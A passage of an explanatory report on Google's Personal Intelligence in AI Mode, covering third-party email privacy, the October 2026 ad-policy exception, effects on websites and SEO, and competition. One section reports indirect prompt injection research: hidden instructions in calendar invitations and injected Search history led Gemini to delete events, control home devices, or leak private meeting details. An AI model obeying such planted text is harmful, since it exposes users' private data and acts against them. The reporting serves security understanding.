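There is a reasonable argument for letting the assistant use emails without each sender's permission. People who send an email give up control over what the recipient does with it. The recipient can forward it to a friend, read it aloud or paste it into a chatbot. Gmail has also had to process incoming mail for decades to filter spam and make messages searchable. If an assistant needed permission from every sender, it couldn't use a booking confirmation to answer a question about a hotel stay until the hotel agreed.

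The argument is weaker for human review and AI training than for search. The sister probably expects Maria's email service to help Maria find her message. She is less likely to expect a summary of it to reach a worker at another company, or the message to become training data. Maria also chooses each message she pastes into a chatbot, whereas connecting her mailbox is a single decision about thousands of messages, most of which she no longer remembers.

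The sister's own settings don't protect her, because her emails are in Maria's mailbox. She may have refused to connect her own apps, or live in France, where Google doesn't offer the feature, but the eligibility rules apply to the person who makes the connection. Her main protection is that Google's filters may remove her name before review or training. She can't see Maria's history or delete anything from it. Data protection law may give her further rights, depending on where she lives.

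Google Photos can sort pictures into face groups, each containing photos that appear to show the same person. The app's Gemini features may guess the ages and locations of the people in a user's top face groups, according to Google, and the user can add names and relationships. Someone without a Google account can therefore have a labeled face group, with an estimated age, in a friend's library.

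If the friend connects that library to Search, Search's policies cover the pictures and "related insights". Google doesn't specify whether Search receives the guesses about age and location. Even without those guesses, a useful family itinerary depends on facts about other people. For example, AI Mode can suggest an interactive museum for the children only if it has inferred from the photos or another source that the family has any.

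Google warns that a person's Search Services History may include someone else's activity if they share a device. For example, a guest who looks up a medical condition on Maria's tablet could leave that search in her history. Using a temporary thread in AI Mode would avoid this.

### Instructions hidden in other people's text

Anyone who knows Maria's address can send her an email that AI Mode may later read. This exposes AI Mode to indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in an email, web page or other material as an instruction. An attacker only needs the system to retrieve the text while answering an ordinary question. The user does nothing wrong and may never see the text.

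The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's question, the emails and the web pages as one long sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which part came from the user and train the model to ignore commands in the rest. This training usually works, but it doesn't separate commands from data as strictly as an ordinary program can, so the model can sometimes follow a message that looks enough like a genuine instruction.

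Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argued in 2025 that the danger is greatest in systems that combine private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. AI Mode with Gmail has the first two, because it reads a private mailbox as well as emails and web pages that anyone could have written. It has fewer ways to send information out than an assistant that can write emails, but its answers contain links, and it can pass items to connected services such as Instacart.

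Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on several of Google's Gemini products. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, it read the invitation and could follow the instructions. In demonstrations, Gemini deleted calendar events and operated lights and window shutters in a connected home. The researchers warned Google in February 2025. Before they published their results that August, Google added defenses such as asking users to confirm certain actions before Gemini carries them out.

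The security company Tenable found a flaw closer to Search, in a version of Gemini that personalized its answers using a person's Search history. In September 2025, Tenable showed that a malicious website could add entries to a visitor's history and that Gemini might then treat them as instructions, which could expose the person's location and the information Gemini had saved about them. Google fixed this flaw and two others that Tenable had found in other Gemini tools. Because a person's history can contain text written by an attacker, a system can't treat everything in an account as trustworthy.

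In January 2026, another security company, Miggo, reported that despite Google's earlier defenses, an attacker's calendar invitation could still make Gemini copy details of a user's private meetings into a new event. In some setups, the attacker could see that event. Google fixed this problem too.

Blocking individual attacks doesn't remove the underlying weakness. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind found that defenses that worked against a fixed set of attacks often failed when the attacker adapted to them. Training Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks made it more resistant, but not immune. The researchers also found that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure, so Google's move to newer models in AI Mode doesn't guarantee better protection against these attacks.

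None of these demonstrations tested AI Mode with a connected mailbox, because Google launched that feature after they appeared. Venkatachary writes that Google has worked to make Personal Intelligence more resistant to prompt injection, but gives no test results. If AI Mode shares an engine and models with the Gemini app, it probably benefits from the same defenses and may have some of the same weaknesses.

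Sussman's experiment with invented brands offers some indirect evidence about AI Mode itself. The planted emails contained no hidden commands, so the experiment did not test prompt injection, but they still changed AI Mode's recommendations. An attacker who wanted to promote a fake shop might therefore not need to take control of the model.

The damage an attack could cause depends on what AI Mode can do. It can read Gmail and Wallet but can't move money, and Google has not announced that it can send emails, so an attack would be more likely to produce a misleading answer or a harmful link than to empty a bank account. Connected services add some risk because a manipulated answer could put the wrong items in an Instacart cart, though the user can check the cart before paying.

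## Can connected emails and photos shape the ads a person sees?

For more than nine years, Google promised not to personalize ads with the content of people's Gmail. On October 16, 2026, it made an exception for anyone who connects Gmail, Photos or Drive to another Google service that has personalized ads, such as Search. Google says it still doesn't base ads directly on an inbox or photo library. But when it takes details from them to tailor answers, it may now use those details to choose ads too.

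### Google's promise, 2017 to 2026

Google's software used to scan emails in free Gmail accounts and match ads to their content, a practice that began with Gmail's launch in 2004, according to TechRadar's *Google promises to stop scanning your inbox to serve up ads*. The scanning led to lawsuits and criticism from privacy advocates. Google never scanned emails for ads in the accounts of businesses that paid for its email service.

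In June 2017, Google announced that it would treat free accounts the same way later that year. It wrote that the content of these accounts "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization", as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Google will no longer scan your emails for targeted ads* (2017). Gmail kept showing ads, but Google chose them using other data, such as searches and YouTube activity. At its I/O conference in May 2021, Google repeated that it never used content from Gmail, Photos or Drive for ads, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). Its privacy policy contained a similar promise.

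Personal Intelligence complicated that promise because details from an email could now appear in a Search conversation, and Google already used Search activity for ads. In March 2026, Google said people who used the feature would see no ads in AI Mode for now, but that it expected to show them ads later.

Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* quotes a Google spokesperson's answer, from the months before the policy change, on whether Google used Personal Intelligence to target ads elsewhere, such as in ordinary searches: "That's not the case today." The article also says that Google uses Search Services History for personalized ads, and that this history can include AI Mode answers based on email. There was therefore already a way for a detail from an email to influence ads, even if Google wasn't using it.

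### What changed on October 16

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* describes three differences between the new policy and the October 1 version.

| Subject | October 1 | October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads based on Gmail, Drive or Photos content | Google doesn't show personalized ads based on it | The same, "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to Google services with personalized ads |
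| Access for other Google services | No such sentence | Users may let Search or the Gemini app access this data, and Search may process some of it to personalize content, including ads |
| What ads can reflect | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |

The first change doesn't mention Search, so it could apply to any Google service with personalized ads. The second mentions both Search and the Gemini app, but mentions ads only for Search. This fits Shah's statement that Google doesn't use data from the Gemini app's connections for ads. In *Blink and you missed it*, Ghedin (2026) reads the change more broadly and warns that anything shared with Gemini or AI Mode could be used for ads. Shah's reading is closer to the current wording, but if Google added personalized ads to the Gemini app, the first change would seem to let it use connected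 data for them.

The third change, which has received less attention, could let Google base an ad on an AI Mode answer that draws on someone's email, because such an answer appears to be "personalized content from Google services".

Google included Drive in the exception before people could connect it to Search. Calendar and Wallet, which AI Mode could also read by late November, don't appear in either version of the sentence about ads. Readers therefore can't tell from that sentence whether an appointment or a card payment can affect their ads.

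Google's privacy page for the AI features in Photos is also easy to misread. At the top, Google still says that personal data in Photos "is never used for ads". Farther down, it adds the exception, with Personal Intelligence in Search as an example. The exception on this page also covers third-party services that support ads, if the user makes Photos data available to them.

### From a hotel booking to an ad

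Google says on its help page for Search that ads won't be based directly on the Gmail inbox or Photos library. It also says that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from them to personalize the experience, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads".

The two statements are compatible if "directly" means that Google doesn't search the mailbox to choose ads. That would be a change from the years before 2017, when Google scanned messages to do so. Under the new policy, an email that Search never uses shouldn't affect any ads. But the word "directly" doesn't limit how much detail Google can use from the emails that Search does retrieve, and a summary of a short email may include everything in it.

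Google's example in the policy is a person who asks Search about a recent hotel booking and gets suggestions for things to do nearby. The example doesn't include an ad, but it is possible to work out how one could follow. Suppose that Maria, who has a hotel booking in Chicago for March 12 to 15, asks AI Mode, "What should we do near our hotel?" Her question doesn't name a city, so an ad matched only to her words might be for a general travel website. AI Mode finds the confirmation email and suggests museums and a boat tour. The booking could then influence ads in three ways:

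- Google could match an ad to the answer. Because the answer is about Chicago, Maria might see an ad for a Chicago boat company.
- Google could use the summary behind the answer. A line such as "two adults, March 12 to 15" would favor a tour that runs on those dates.
- Google could use her saved history. A week later, Maria might see ads for suitcases.

In the first case, the city comes from Maria's email even if the system that chooses the ad sees only AI Mode's answer.

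Google hasn't said which of these methods it uses, but its statements don't rule out any of them. In October it told the news site Ars Technica that it would still match ads to what a person asks, what the answer is about and what interests that person. The help page allows the use of summaries. Google also says that saved history helps tailor a person's experience "across Google", including ads, so the suitcase ads might appear outside AI Mode. It hasn't said whether details from connected apps already influence ads in other products, such as YouTube.

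### Sensitive facts and what advertisers can see

Google says it won't use sensitive facts about a person, such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation, to personalize ads. Under that rule, the knee surgery mentioned in Maria's confirmation email shouldn't lead to ads for knee braces. Google's *How Gmail ads work* also lists sensitive financial categories. That page is about ads in Gmail, but if the same rule applies in Search, it should protect people who connect Wallet.

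The rule limits how Google targets ads, but ads can still be about health. *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google recently began allowing ads for certain pharmaceutical products in AI Mode and AI Overviews. If Maria asked about pain after knee surgery, Google could match a painkiller ad to her question without using any personal data.

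The rule would be harder to apply if Maria asked for activities that suited her recovery. AI Mode might find the surgery in her email and suggest sights that require little walking, and Google might then match a bus tour ad to that answer. Maria's health would have influenced the ad, but Google might not count this as personalization based on health. Google has not explained how the rule applies to ads matched to a tailored answer.

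Advertisers don't get access to a person's inbox or photos. Sood (2026) reports in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that Google also says it doesn't give advertisers identifying details, such as a name or email address, without the person's permission. The boat company therefore can't look up Maria's booking. But if she clicks on its ad for a Chicago boat tour, the company can infer that the person who clicked is probably planning to be in Chicago. If she buys a ticket, it also learns her name and the date.

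### Where ads appear in AI Mode

Google (2025) announced in May 2025 that it would bring ads to AI Mode. People who used Personal Intelligence were exempt until the fall of 2026. TechSpot reported on October 25 that Google had started testing ads for them, and three days later *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) described those ads as recently launched.

Google shows ads within or beside an answer, in sections labeled "Sponsored", when a question has commercial relevance. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) reports a July analysis that found text ads on nearly a third of commercial keywords. The advertisers were rarely among the sources AI Mode used, so buying an ad and being cited in the answer seem largely separate.

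On October 28, Google announced ads on follow-up questions in the US. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who searches for a laptop, asks to see only models under $1,000 and gets an ad with the second answer. In *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, Schwartz (2026) reports seeing such ads on November 6. Follow-up questions could make connected data more useful for advertising, because a conversation that starts with a vague question about a trip may end with a specific product, date and budget.

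Google also extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the UK by the end of the year. The UK could therefore get the ads before it gets Personal Intelligence.

Users may also see more ads in each answer. *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reports up to four for a single query, the same number that Google has officially allowed above ordinary results since 2016. Google told investors that it would show more ads in AI Mode and show them more often. Ads brought in 73% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2025, and Sood notes that growth in its core advertising business slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Google therefore has a strong reason to put ads in AI Mode, but these figures don't show how much it expects to earn from connected data.

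Ads can be hard to tell apart from the answer. In September, Google tested ads written like ordinary AI Mode text, with normal-looking links and the word "Sponsored" above them (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). The resemblance matters more when the answer is personal. If AI Mode has just recommended a coat because it suits Maria's trip and taste, she could easily mistake a sponsored coat in the same style for another personal recommendation.

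Google says people click on sponsored and unpaid items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. That could mean the ads are about as useful as the other items, or that people don't notice the "sponsored" label. Schwartz questioned whether the same would hold for text links.

### Did people agree to this?

Google's main reply to critics, made in the first sentence of its statement to Ars Technica, is that connecting apps is entirely optional. The exception doesn't affect people who never connect an app, and people who connect one can disconnect it later.

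The critics mainly argue that people who agreed to better answers did not agree to ads. Sood writes that someone may be comfortable with Google using their information to answer a question but not to decide which ads might interest them. Shah doubts that most people would have agreed to the ad clause if Google had asked. Ghedin adds that Google prompts people to try its AI features so often that they can easily share something without noticing.

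The criticism is strongest for people who connected their apps before October 16, because Google's policy then still ruled out personalized ads based on Gmail, Drive or Photos content. Google said in March that it expected to show ads to Personal Intelligence users, but showing people ads is different from using their email to choose those ads. Google's reply is more convincing for people who connected later, because the policy and help page mentioned ads by then. They still had to accept both uses together, since Google offers no separate choice about whether connected data can influence ads.

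Email is also unusually valuable to advertisers. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Fast Company Middle East that email reveals travel plans, purchases and life events, and often predicts people's behavior better than their browsing does. A hotel confirmation for Chicago, for example, is much stronger evidence of a trip than reading about the city.

#### Were existing users told?

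*The ad exception* cites a report in The Verge that the change applies to people who had already connected Gmail or Photos. Google published the new wording, and its current *Privacy Policy* shows an effective date and links to earlier versions, so a user could find the change by comparing the versions.

There is no public evidence that Google notified connected users of the change or asked them to agree again. The press first reported the change on October 23, a week after it took effect, when Android Authority noticed the new wording. If Google had emailed everyone with a connected mailbox, reporters would probably have heard sooner, but it may still have messaged some users or shown a notice inside the product.

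### Can a user refuse the ads and keep the answers?

Press reports disagree about opting out. In *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, Sattelberg (2026) says that people can't opt out, apparently meaning that they can't do so without disabling Personal Intelligence. Similarly, according to the headline of *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads* (Mehrotra, 2026), opting out limits the feature. TechSpot reports that people can also turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center, Google's ad settings page.

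Google's pages support TechSpot. On a page about websites and apps that use its services, Google says it won't personalize a person's ads if their ad personalization setting is off. It makes a similar promise for ads in Gmail. When only subscribers could use Personal Intelligence, Google didn't include ad personalization among the settings it required, so a user should be able to turn ad personalization off and still get tailored answers.

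Those pages are older than the October change and none is specifically about ads in AI Mode, so they don't fully settle the question. With personalization off, Google can still choose ads based on a person's current search terms, general location and the topic of the page they are viewing. If Google treats an AI Mode answer like a web page, Maria could still see an ad for a Chicago boat tour because the answer is about Chicago. Google has not said whether it would count that ad as personalized.

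| What the user does | Effect on tailored answers | Effect on ads |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off ad personalization | None expected | No personalized ads, but ads can still match the question and perhaps the answer |
| Disconnects Gmail and Photos from Search | AI Mode stops using these apps | Google gets no new details from them, but can still use what it has saved |
| Deletes Search Services History | AI Mode can still use connected apps, but has less past activity | Google can no longer use the deleted history |
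| Uses connected apps only in the Gemini app | Available there, but not in AI Mode | Google doesn't use this data for ads, according to Shah |

Turning off ad personalization affects far more than connected data, so someone who likes ads based on their searches but doesn't want Google to use their email for ads has to give up the search-based ads too. To be sure that new emails can't influence their ads, even through an answer, a person has to disconnect Gmail from Search.

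### Reactions from regulators and privacy groups

*The ad exception* found no public response from data protection authorities or advocacy groups as of November 1. No regulatory investigation or court case about the change was publicly known by early December. Google hadn't launched Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in the European Union, which may partly explain the lack of response there.

Before the change, Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, told Fast Company Middle East it was "unacceptable" that a journalist had to ask Google how people's emails might be linked to its ad targeting. Google has since answered part of that question in its policy and on its help page, but it still hasn't explained how a detail from an email would reach an ad.

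Some existing laws could give people a way to object to ads based on their personal data. In Taiwan, where people can connect their apps to Search, a company that uses personal data for marketing must stop when the person objects, and must offer a way to object the first time it markets to them. South Korea's privacy regulator proposed in January 2024 that advertisers could use data about online behavior without consent if it didn't identify anyone, but would need consent to identify a person. Neither the law nor the proposal was written with connected mailboxes in mind, and it is unclear how either would treat an ad chosen from a summary of someone's email.

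## What changes for websites and shops that depend on Google Search?

AI answers send fewer visitors to websites and shops that rely on Google, as a randomized experiment and several weaker studies show. Separately, Personal Intelligence makes it harder for them to know how often Google recommends them, because two people who ask the same question can get different recommendations. It is much less clear whether tailored answers move sales toward brands that people already buy.

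### From a position to a percentage

For most of Google's history, a site could describe its standing in Search with a number, such as position 3 for a shop that came third in the results for "winter coats". Companies that do search engine optimization (SEO), which makes sites more visible in search results, use software that runs a query and records where each site appears. The number was never exact because, according to Google, results vary with location, language and device even when personalization is off. But most ordinary results were the same for everyone, so a shop could learn roughly what most people saw from one measurement.

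AI answers weaken this measure even without personal data. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a study in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times in total. The study was by Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers. The chance of getting the same list of brands twice from ChatGPT or Google was below 1%, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, and the same list in the same order appeared less than 0.1% of the time. The share of answers that included a brand was steadier than the brand's position.

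A shop can estimate that share by sampling. Suppose a tracking company asks AI Mode where to buy a coat 100 times, and one shop appears in 40 of the answers. The shop's estimated visibility is 40%, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.096

If a shop appears in 40 of 100 sampled answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 30% and 50%. If the shop appears in 46 answers the next month, chance alone could explain the rise. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

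The calculation assumes that the 100 answers resemble the ones real customers get. With Personal Intelligence, they may not. Suppose that 20% of the people who ask have the shop's receipts in a connected mailbox. AI Mode names the shop in 80% of its answers to them and in 30% of its answers to everyone else:

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.40

The shop's real visibility is 40%, but testing with an account that has an empty mailbox would give about 30%. Asking 10,000 times would shrink the margin of error to one percentage point, but the estimate would still be about 30%. Even the correct average wouldn't show how often the shop reaches people who have never bought from it, which is what a growing shop most needs to know.

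Tracking tools that use their own accounts cannot capture answers tailored to real accounts. Gabe argues that no tracking tool can, but a company could recruit real users. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to record the searches and clicks of more than 1,000 paid participants, including what some typed into AI Mode. A similar panel could measure tailored answers, although people willing to share answers based on their own email might not be typical users.

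The wording of the question also affects the results. Sussman points out that many tracking setups use a single prompt per topic, which would miss large differences between prompts like those in the invented-brands experiment.

Google produces every answer, so it could supply the missing numbers. *Google Launches Personal Intelligence In AI Mode*, from Search Engine Journal, reported that at the January launch Google had shared no data on how Personal Intelligence affects traffic or which sites AI Mode cites. Google later added some AI reporting for site owners, but Seer Interactive expected it to be "mostly useless" because it leaves out the queries (*Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026*). Without the queries, a shop can't tell whether it appeared in a search for "coat for my trip" or for its own name.

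### Do tailored answers favor brands people already buy?

One worry is that Personal Intelligence could favor brands that people already buy. In Google's launch announcement, Robby Stein describes discovering and buying an unfamiliar style of sneakers, but he was already a customer of the brand. He doesn't say whether AI Mode considered other brands. Google also says that AI Mode takes into account where people shop, so familiar retailers could benefit too.

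This advantage could grow with each purchase. A receipt in a customer's mailbox makes AI Mode more likely to recommend the same shop again, and that recommendation may lead to another purchase and another receipt. A new company has no receipts in anyone's mailbox, so it has to win its first sale some other way.

The advantage may begin even before a purchase. *The Search Result Just Stopped Being Public*, by the marketing agency Xponent21, describes two hypothetical homeowners in Richmond who ask for the best metal roof for a hot climate. One has a four-month-old estimate from a local roofer in Gmail. If both have connected their accounts, that roofer has an edge with this homeowner that competitors can't match.

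The roofer example also shows that a familiar business can be small. A shop with a few hundred loyal customers could appear in the answers those customers get, even if it never reached the first page of ordinary results. In one of Gabe's tests, the Gemini app responded to a request for recipes with Inspired Taste, a recipe site Gabe often visits.

Tailored answers could also help specialized sellers find new customers. A shop that sells only windproof coats in tall sizes will probably lose a search for "coats" to department stores. But when AI Mode can use the buyer's size and the details of their March trip to Chicago, the small shop may be the best match. Any seller with a suitable coat can benefit if AI Mode infers a size, style or budget from a receipt, whereas inferring a favorite brand benefits that brand. Google's coat example includes both kinds of inference, the brands a person prefers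 and their "preferred look".

Sussman's experiment is the closest evidence, and it gives each side some support. After the team planted emails and photos, the share of the connected account's answers with a planted brand in the top three rose from 4.5% to 24.9%. The coffee machine maker Ratio and the shoe brand Salomon gained a great deal, while the marketing agency RevenueZen gained much less. The invented brands had no customers, reviews or websites, yet they appeared in more than a third of the relevant answers, so a company doesn't have to be well known to benefit from an email. Real brands recommended by email appeared in 55.8% of answers, but AI Mode can recommend a real brand without any email, so the gap doesn't show how much being well known adds.

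Results from Sussman's own account, which has years of history, fit the familiarity argument better. Some brands from that history appeared much more often than they did in the control account. But the results come from one person's mailbox, and the brands someone buys from may also be popular in general.

The emails planted in Seer Interactive's experiment were recommendations, though Seer describes the result as showing that receipts in Gmail led to more mentions. An email that praises a shoe for a particular use gives the model more information than a receipt with a price and an order number, so the experiment can't show how much a purchase affects AI Mode's answers. It also counted how often AI Mode recommended products, not how many were sold.

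### How many people still click?

The evidence on clicks is stronger, but it concerns AI answers in general. Fortune (2025) reported Pew Research Center data in July showing that 8% of users clicked an ordinary result when a search produced an AI summary, about half the share among users who saw no summary. The analysis covered 900 US adults over a month, according to Thubron's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. It was observational, so part of the gap may come from the questions themselves, since people who ask simple factual questions may be less likely to click with or without a summary.

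Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a press release from a company that sells marketing software, reports a larger effect. Ahrefs compared clickthrough rates for 300,000 keywords before and after the launch of AI Overviews and concluded that the summaries lowered the rate for top-ranking pages by 58%. Eight months earlier, it had estimated 34.5%. Because the comparison covers a long period, it may also reflect other changes in Search.

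*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that English Wikipedia articles lost about 15% of their traffic after AI search summaries launched in the US. It compares them with the corresponding articles in other languages, which the launch presumably didn't affect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* describes businesses that report much larger losses. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These cases don't show how common such losses are.

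Agarwal and Sen's test is the strongest because it randomly assigned people to different versions of Search. In January and February 2026, 1,065 US desktop users used their Chrome extension for two weeks. One group used Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Over 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode for every search.

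AI Overviews appeared for about 42% of queries. On those queries, people clicked unpaid links 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 times when they saw it, a reduction of 38%. The two groups behaved about the same on queries that didn't trigger a summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. The reduction is 39.8% in a June revision of the paper, according to PPC Land.

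Almost all of the loss in clicks came from summaries at the top of the page. The site in first place lost the most, with 0.12 clicks per search below a summary compared with 0.23 without one. A site in that position therefore gets about half as many clicks on pages with a summary at the top, even if a rank tracker shows no change. Clicks on ads didn't change measurably.

The next table covers all queries, including those without a summary, and counts only clicks on unpaid links.

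| Version of Search | Clicks per 100 searches | Searches without a click |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews hidden | 64 | 50% |
| Ordinary Search with AI Overviews | 52 | 60% |
| AI Mode | 36 | 70% |

People in AI Mode clicked about 31% less than those using ordinary Search. This result is less reliable than the one for AI Overviews, because many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or bypassed it. Those who stayed may have been happier with AI answers and less inclined to click anyway. But Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, so clicks per question could be lower than the table shows.

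#### Google's reply

Google has long maintained that AI Overviews don't take clicks from websites, according to Thubron. Ahrefs cites a narrower claim by Google, that links get a higher clickthrough rate inside an AI Overview than they would outside it. That could be true even if total clicks fell. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket, a competition policy site, that links cited in the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks.

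Google also says the remaining visits are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how often they left right away. They didn't report purchases, so visitors who arrive through a summary could still be more likely to buy. People without AI Overviews were just as satisfied with Search, so the experiment also offers little support for the idea that benefits to users make up for websites' losses.

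#### What personalization adds

None of these studies measures the effect of Personal Intelligence. Google added it to AI Mode on January 22, partway through Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and at first only paying subscribers who opted in could use it, so it can explain very little of the loss they found. It can explain none of the loss in the Pew data, which are from 2025.

To isolate the effect of personalization, researchers would have to compare AI Mode with and without connected apps. Suppose people in AI Mode make 36 clicks per 100 searches without connected apps and 30 with them. Personalization would then account for six lost clicks, and the 16 lost between ordinary Search and AI Mode without connected apps would have a different cause.

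Personal Intelligence could also reduce visits to some websites, as Search Engine Journal suggested in January, because personal context might help settle some informational questions without a visit to any site. Shoppers, though, usually have to visit a shop to buy the coat AI Mode recommends, and they may be more willing to click if the coat suits them. If a site lost traffic in 2026, there is much stronger evidence that AI answers in general were the cause than that Personal Intelligence was.

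### What search marketers expect

On November 24, 2026, the day after Google announced the Wallet, Drive and Gemini connections, Search Engine Journal published Roger Montti's *Google's Expansion Of Personal Intelligence Will Change SEO*. Montti (2026) argues that Google is joining its products in a way that "could fundamentally change" what SEO means. Google's announcement confirms that it is joining its products, but the change to SEO is a forecast, worded more confidently in the headline ("will") than in the summary below it ("could").

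Sussman found that something outside the public web can change which brands AI Mode recommends, which makes the forecast plausible. But nobody outside Google knows how many people have connected their apps, so the effect on a typical shop could still be small. Public web pages also remained important in the experiment, so a shop still needs pages that Google can find and cite. According to Search Engine Journal, other brands' sites made up about 49% of the sources, and mentions without any source were the least common kind.

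Google may go further. *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a Business Insider report on an internal roadmap that Liz Reid, the head of Search, shared with some employees in October. The plan is for Search to learn people's interests, favorite creators and subscriptions, and eventually act for them (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search to become personal knowledge agent in 2027*). That would extend the question of familiar brands to news sites and individual writers, though Google could change the plan.

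Marketers are already advising companies. Gabe tells them to build a brand that people seek out and to try Personal Intelligence themselves. In a post reproduced by Near Media, Sussman says brands have to earn a place in a person's data before the person searches, through newsletters, receipts and support messages. Seer Interactive suggests working with the people who send a company's emails and those who decide where its logo appears. The experiment supports the email suggestion much better than the logo one, since brands planted by email appeared in 53.6% of answers and brands planted in photos in only 10.5%.

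Agencies that give this advice also sell marketing services, so they have a reason to present the change as urgent, though Sussman does warn companies against spamming people. Even useful emails might bring less benefit than the experiment suggests once competitors send them too. If every coat shop sends a detailed guide to winter coats, AI Mode will find all the guides in the same mailbox, and no shop will gain much from sending one.

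## Does access to personal data protect Google from rivals, and what do regulators allow?

Google's access to personal data probably makes some people less likely to switch to a rival. The advantage is smaller for email than for photos and past searches, because people can already connect Gmail to other companies' assistants. A US court and the European Commission have each ordered Google to share data about what people search for in general, but not anyone's emails. EU law also limits how Google can combine Gmail with Search, and Google's US terms would probably not satisfy that law.

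### The data-advantage argument

Bloomberg's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026) described the January launch as Google's latest attempt to stay ahead of competitors such as OpenAI. Fortune suggested the attempt might work because Google already has people's searches, emails and calendars, data that other companies may find hard to match.

If a rival built a model as good as Gemini, it would start with no information about Maria, so she would have to provide details about her trip and her tastes. Economists call this extra effort a switching cost. It can grow over time, since each Google search adds to Google's record of her but not to the rival's.

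The main reply is that Google isn't the only company that can use this data. If a rival can read the same mailbox, the hotel booking helps it just as much, and Maria loses only the data that the rival can't reach. How much that is depends on the type of data:

- Gmail lets outside apps read a person's mail with permission. A rival can search ten years of messages soon after Maria connects it, and it also sees new ones.
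- Google Photos is more closed. In March 2025, Google stopped letting outside apps read a whole library, so they can use only pictures they added themselves or that the user picks. A rival can't look through old vacations for a habit like the ice cream selfies in Google's example.
- People can export their search history with Google Takeout, but a single export goes out of date as soon as they search again.

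Google also sets the terms of access and can narrow them, as it did with Photos. The reply is therefore strongest for email, but only while Google keeps Gmail open to competitors.

Fortune expected the feature to strengthen Google's competitive position only if many people adopted it. Google hasn't published how many people use it or whether they are less likely to leave.

### What rival assistants can read

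Several competitors can read Gmail with the user's permission. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot had long-term memory, connections to Gmail and Google Drive, and "Actions" that book tickets and make reservations. Anthropic had just launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works in a person's files.

OpenAI began letting ChatGPT subscribers connect Gmail and Google Calendar in August 2025. ChatGPT could already use what it remembered about a person when it searched the web, so if a vegan asked for nearby restaurants, it might search for vegan ones.

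Companies change these products often, so the table dates each entry.

| Assistant | Personal data | Access | Web search | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | Gmail, Photos, Calendar; Wallet rolling out | By permission | Part of Google Search | November 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook, OneDrive | By permission | Uses Microsoft's Bing | January 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Gmail, Google Calendar, past chats | By permission for Google apps | Built in | Late 2025 |
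| Claude | Gmail, Google Calendar, chosen files | By permission | Built in | January 2026 |
| Apple's Siri | Mail, messages and photos on the device (announced) | Through the device | No search engine of its own | January 2026 |

Microsoft is the rival most like Google, because it also has an email service, a search engine and an assistant. Someone who keeps their mail in Outlook would gain little from connecting an empty Gmail account to AI Mode.

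Apple has a different kind of advantage, since iPhones hold messages and photos that Google may never see. In 2024, Apple announced a version of Siri that would use this data, but later postponed it. In January 2026, Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. Google can therefore profit from personal assistants even where another company controls the data.

### The US search monopoly case

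In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025, he ruled that, as a remedy, Google must give qualified competitors some data from its search index (its database of web pages) and some data on how people interact with results. He banned exclusive deals but let Google keep paying Apple and others for placement, and he did not make it sell its Chrome browser.

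Index data helps a competitor find pages, and interaction data helps it learn which pages people prefer. Neither includes the contents of Gmail or Google Photos. A competitor with all the data in the order could improve its results for "windproof coats" but would not learn that Maria is flying to Chicago.

The payments may matter more for Personal Intelligence. People who use Google Search because it came with their phone are more likely to see an invitation to connect Gmail and less likely to connect it elsewhere.

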